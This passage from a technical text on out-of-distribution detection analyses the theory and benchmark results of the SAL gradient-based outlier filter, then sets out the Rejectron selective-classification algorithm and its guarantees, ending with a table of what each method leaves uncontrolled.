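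The theory excludes this failure by requiring the network to fit the ID data well. It assumes bounded parameters and a non-negative loss that is $\beta$-smooth, meaning the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the change in the parameters. It also assumes that the predicted label has the lowest loss. For such a loss, the squared length of a gradient is at most $2\beta$ times the loss. Let $R^*_{\text{in}}$ be the lowest ID classification risk the network can attain. The average squared gradient on ID data is then at most about $2\beta R^*_{\text{in}}$, and subtracting the average gradient can raise this bound to $8\beta R^*_{\text{in}}$. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction $8\beta R^*_{\text{in}}/T$ of the ID inputs in the mixture become candidates, apart from sampling error.

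For outliers, Du and colleagues assume a discrepancy $\zeta$: for every ID classifier with low enough risk, the average gradients on ID data and on the mixture are more than $\zeta$ apart. They derive a lower bound on the average outlier score,

$$a = \frac{0.98\,\eta^2\zeta^2 - 8\beta R^*_{\text{in}}}{\pi},$$

where $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1 for which $(1-\eta)^2\zeta^2$ exceeds $8\beta R^*_{\text{in}}$. If no score can exceed $M$, an average of at least $a$ limits the share of outliers that score below $T$ to

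$$\frac{1 - a/M}{1 - T/M}.$$

The printed theorem has $a$ where this argument gives $a/M$. The printed version can't be right in general. Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies every score by 100, so the filter selects the same inputs once $T$ is rescaled, yet the printed bound can fall to zero.

With $M$ restored, the bound is weak at low contamination. The mixture's average gradient differs from the ID average only because of the outliers, so $\zeta$ is less than $\pi$ times the distance $D$ between the average ID and outlier gradients. Then $a$ is less than $\pi D^2$. When the ID risk is close to zero, $D^2$ is at most about $M$, so at $\pi = 0.1$ the theorem can't guarantee that the filter catches more than about 10% of outliers.

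The filter is better than this bound implies. Since $v$ maximizes the sum of squared projections, that sum is at least as large as it would be along the average outlier gradient. When the ID risk is near zero, the average outlier score is therefore about $D^2$ or more, whatever the contamination. Even so, if that average were half the maximum score, it would guarantee detection of at most half of the outliers.

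Let $\lambda$ be the bound on the share of outliers that the filter misses, and let $L$ be the largest possible loss of the second classifier $g$. With probability at least 0.89, and with large enough samples, the main theorem gives

$$R(\hat g) \le \min_g R(g) + \frac{3.5L\lambda}{1-\lambda} + \frac{9(1-\pi)L\beta R^*_{\text{in}}}{\pi(1-\lambda)T} + \text{sampling error}.$$

Here $R$ is the sum of the average losses on ID data and on outliers. The term with $\lambda$ accounts for outliers that the filter misses, and the term with $R^*_{\text{in}}$ accounts for ID inputs among the candidates. The sampling error shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of network parameters. Du and colleagues train a network with about two million parameters on 25,000 labeled images, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for their experiments.

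In direct measurements on CIFAR-10, with photographs of textures as the outliers, the filter wrongly kept 1.8% of the ID inputs as candidate outliers and missed 17% of the true outliers. On CIFAR-100, where classification is harder, it kept 3.7% and missed 30%. At these rates and 10% contamination, ID images make up about 16% of the candidates on CIFAR-10 and 32% on CIFAR-100.

The table gives the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate, with CIFAR-100 as ID data and 10% contamination. Du and colleagues call this FPR95, which reverses the roles the two rates had earlier. The average covers five outlier sets. ASH was the best method that doesn't use unlabeled data, and WOODS trains on the whole mixture under constraints. GradNorm scores an input by the length of a gradient instead of the gradient's projection on $v$.

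| Method | House numbers | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH, ID data only | 21.4% | 68.4% | 40.9% | 42.8% |
| Outlier exposure on the whole mixture | 1.6% | 60.2% | 27.9% | 18.9% |
| WOODS | 0.1% | 29.6% | 9.1% | 7.8% |
| SAL with GradNorm as the filter | 1.1% | 62.1% | 50.4% | 23.8% |
| SAL | 0.1% | 3.5% | 5.7% | 1.9% |

SAL was the best of the methods compared in 2024, and most of its advantage came on photographs of places. Filtering with GradNorm gave a higher average miss rate than using the whole mixture, so the choice of filter matters. In each test, the outliers came from the same dataset as the outliers in the mixture, which is the easiest case for such methods.

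The filter can miss outliers that the network classifies confidently. With the usual cross-entropy loss, every gradient is proportional to the gap between the softmax probabilities and the predicted label. This gap is small for the wolf in the earlier example, which the network labels "dog" with probability 0.93, so the wolf's score may be similar to that of an ID input.

*Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) includes a chapter on SAL that repeats the earlier claims about its theory. Peng and colleagues' sorting method came out the same year.

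### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

Liu and colleagues say that a guarantee like theirs makes no sense against an adversary, who can change the outliers after training. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, allow test inputs of any origin by promising something else. Their learner has $n$ labeled training inputs from $P_{\text{in}}$ and $n$ unlabeled test inputs from an arbitrary distribution $Q$. A fixed rule $f$, from a class $C$ of VC dimension $d$, gives the correct label, 0 or 1, of every training and test input. The learner outputs a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs that it is willing to classify, and it rejects all others. Goldwasser and colleagues bound two rates:

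$$\text{FA} = P_{\text{in}}(x \notin S), \qquad \text{Err} = Q\big(x \in S \text{ and } h(x) \ne f(x)\big).$$

Without the unlabeled test inputs, the learner would have to choose $S$ in advance, and an adversary could then fill the test set with copies of any misclassified input in $S$.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, starts by accepting every input and choosing a classifier $h$ in $C$ that makes no errors on the training data. It then searches $C$ for a classifier $c$ that agrees with $h$ on all training inputs but disagrees with it on as many accepted test inputs as possible. If these disagreements make up more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, Rejectron rejects every input where $c$ and $h$ differ and searches again. Otherwise it stops.

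Each search runs ordinary ERM once on an artificial dataset containing $n+1$ copies of each training input, labeled by $h$, and one copy of each accepted test input, with the opposite of $h$'s label. Because of the copies, disagreeing with $h$ on even one training input adds more errors than it could avoid on the test inputs.

In the earlier example, ID data are uniform on $[0,1]$ and outliers are uniform on $[0.8, 1.8]$, with half of the test inputs from each. Let $C$ contain all intervals, and let the correct label be 1 between 0.5 and 1.5 and 0 elsewhere. The training data show where the interval starts but not where it ends, so $h$ might give label 1 only to inputs between 0.5 and 1. The interval from 0.5 to 1.8 also fits the training data but disagrees with $h$ on 40% of the test inputs, so Rejectron rejects everything between 1 and 1.8. On the remaining inputs, classifiers that fit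 the training data can disagree with $h$ only in a tiny region near 0.5, so Rejectron stops.

The learner accepts inputs in the overlap between 0.8 and 1 and labels them all correctly, including the outliers. Overlap ruled out detection when the outlier share was unknown, because the right answer depended on which distribution an input came from. Here the right answer is $f(x)$ for either source, so the learner need not reject an outlier that it labels correctly.

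Goldwasser and colleagues also show that the learner rejects few test inputs of kinds common in the ID data. In any region where $Q$'s density is at most $\Lambda$ times $P_{\text{in}}$'s, the rejected inputs make up at most $\Lambda \cdot \text{FA}$ of the test stream. Over the whole test stream, the rejection rate is at most FA plus the total variation distance between $P_{\text{in}}$ and $Q$. In the example, this distance is 0.4, which matches the 40% that Rejectron rejects.

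### Why Rejectron's guarantee holds

The error bound holds because $f$ is in $C$ and, like $h$, is correct on all training inputs. If $h$ still misclassified accepted inputs that made up more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, the search could choose $c = f$ and Rejectron wouldn't stop.

The bound on false alarms relies on Rejectron never rejecting a training input. Each round rejects more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. The accepted set therefore depends on about $1/\varepsilon$ classifiers, and its complexity is about $d/\varepsilon$. The usual realizable bound implies that a set this complex that contains all $n$ training inputs leaves out at most $d/(\varepsilon n)$ of the ID distribution, up to logarithmic factors. A smaller $\varepsilon$ lowers the error but raises this bound, and the two are equal when $\varepsilon$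 is about $\sqrt{d/n}$.

With the constants, the theorem states that for every $P_{\text{in}}$ and $Q$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{FA} \le \varepsilon^*, \qquad \text{Err} \le 2\varepsilon^*, \qquad \varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

For VC dimension $d = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, about 440,000 labeled inputs and as many unlabeled ones are enough to keep false alarms below 5% and errors below 10%. Doubling $d$ roughly doubles both sample sizes.

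In ordinary realizable learning, the error shrinks like $d/n$, so halving it takes about twice as much data. Here, halving it takes about four times as much. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can avoid this, since the expected sum of the two rates is at least a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$ even with unlimited unlabeled inputs.

A companion theorem covers an adversary who sees the training data and $h$ and can then replace any of the test inputs. The learner still errs on at most a small share of that test set. If the adversary repeats one misclassified input many times, the copies form a large group on which $f$ and $h$ disagree, so Rejectron must reject them before it can stop.

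The experiments test this on handwritten letters. The training data are examples of eight lowercase letters. Half of each test set is ordinary lowercase letters, and the other half is either capitals or thousands of almost identical copies of misclassified letters. Goldwasser and colleagues use a simplified, single-round method that trains a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and rejects those that look most like test inputs. It had low false-alarm and error rates on both test sets. SelectiveNet, which uses only training data to learn when to abstain, had a reported error rate of 0.8% with capitals but 76.8% with the repeated letters.

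The guarantee weakens if no rule in $C$ is perfect. If the best rule has an error rate of up to $\eta$ on both training and test data, no learner can guarantee that the false-alarm and error rates are both below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. At $\eta = 2\%$, this limit is 5%.

Rejectron can also act as a detector. Suppose every training input has label 0, and label 1 marks what the user wants to catch, such as illegal images. Then $h$ can label everything 0, and each round rejects a region that contains many test inputs but no training inputs. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis's learner for shifted unlabeled data combines several detectors similarly. In this use, an outlier that lies among the ID data has label 0, so accepting it doesn't count as an error. The guarantee therefore doesn't help a user find counterfeit parts whose measurements exactly match those of genuine ones.

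### What each promise leaves uncontrolled

| Procedure | Main assumptions | Promise | Left uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold from subtracted scores | A valid upper limit on π, and test outliers distributed like those in the mixture | The miss rate stays below a chosen level | The false-alarm rate |
| Gradient filter and classifier | ID classes that the network fits almost perfectly, and outliers with large gradients | The total loss on ID data and outliers is close to the best attainable | How the loss divides between false alarms and misses, and what happens to outliers with small gradients |
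| Rejectron | A rule from a known class that gives the correct label of every training and test input | Few ID inputs rejected, and few test inputs accepted with a wrong label | How many test inputs it rejects, and how many outliers it accepts |

Users can measure some of what these procedures don't control. They can estimate the false-alarm rate of any of them from held-out ID data, and how often Rejectron rejects inputs from held-out test data. The miss rate of the gradient-trained classifier is harder to check, because calculating it from unlabeled data again requires knowing the contamination. Rejectron's error guarantee doesn't cover a photograph of a house number given to an animal classifier, because the photograph has no correct label.
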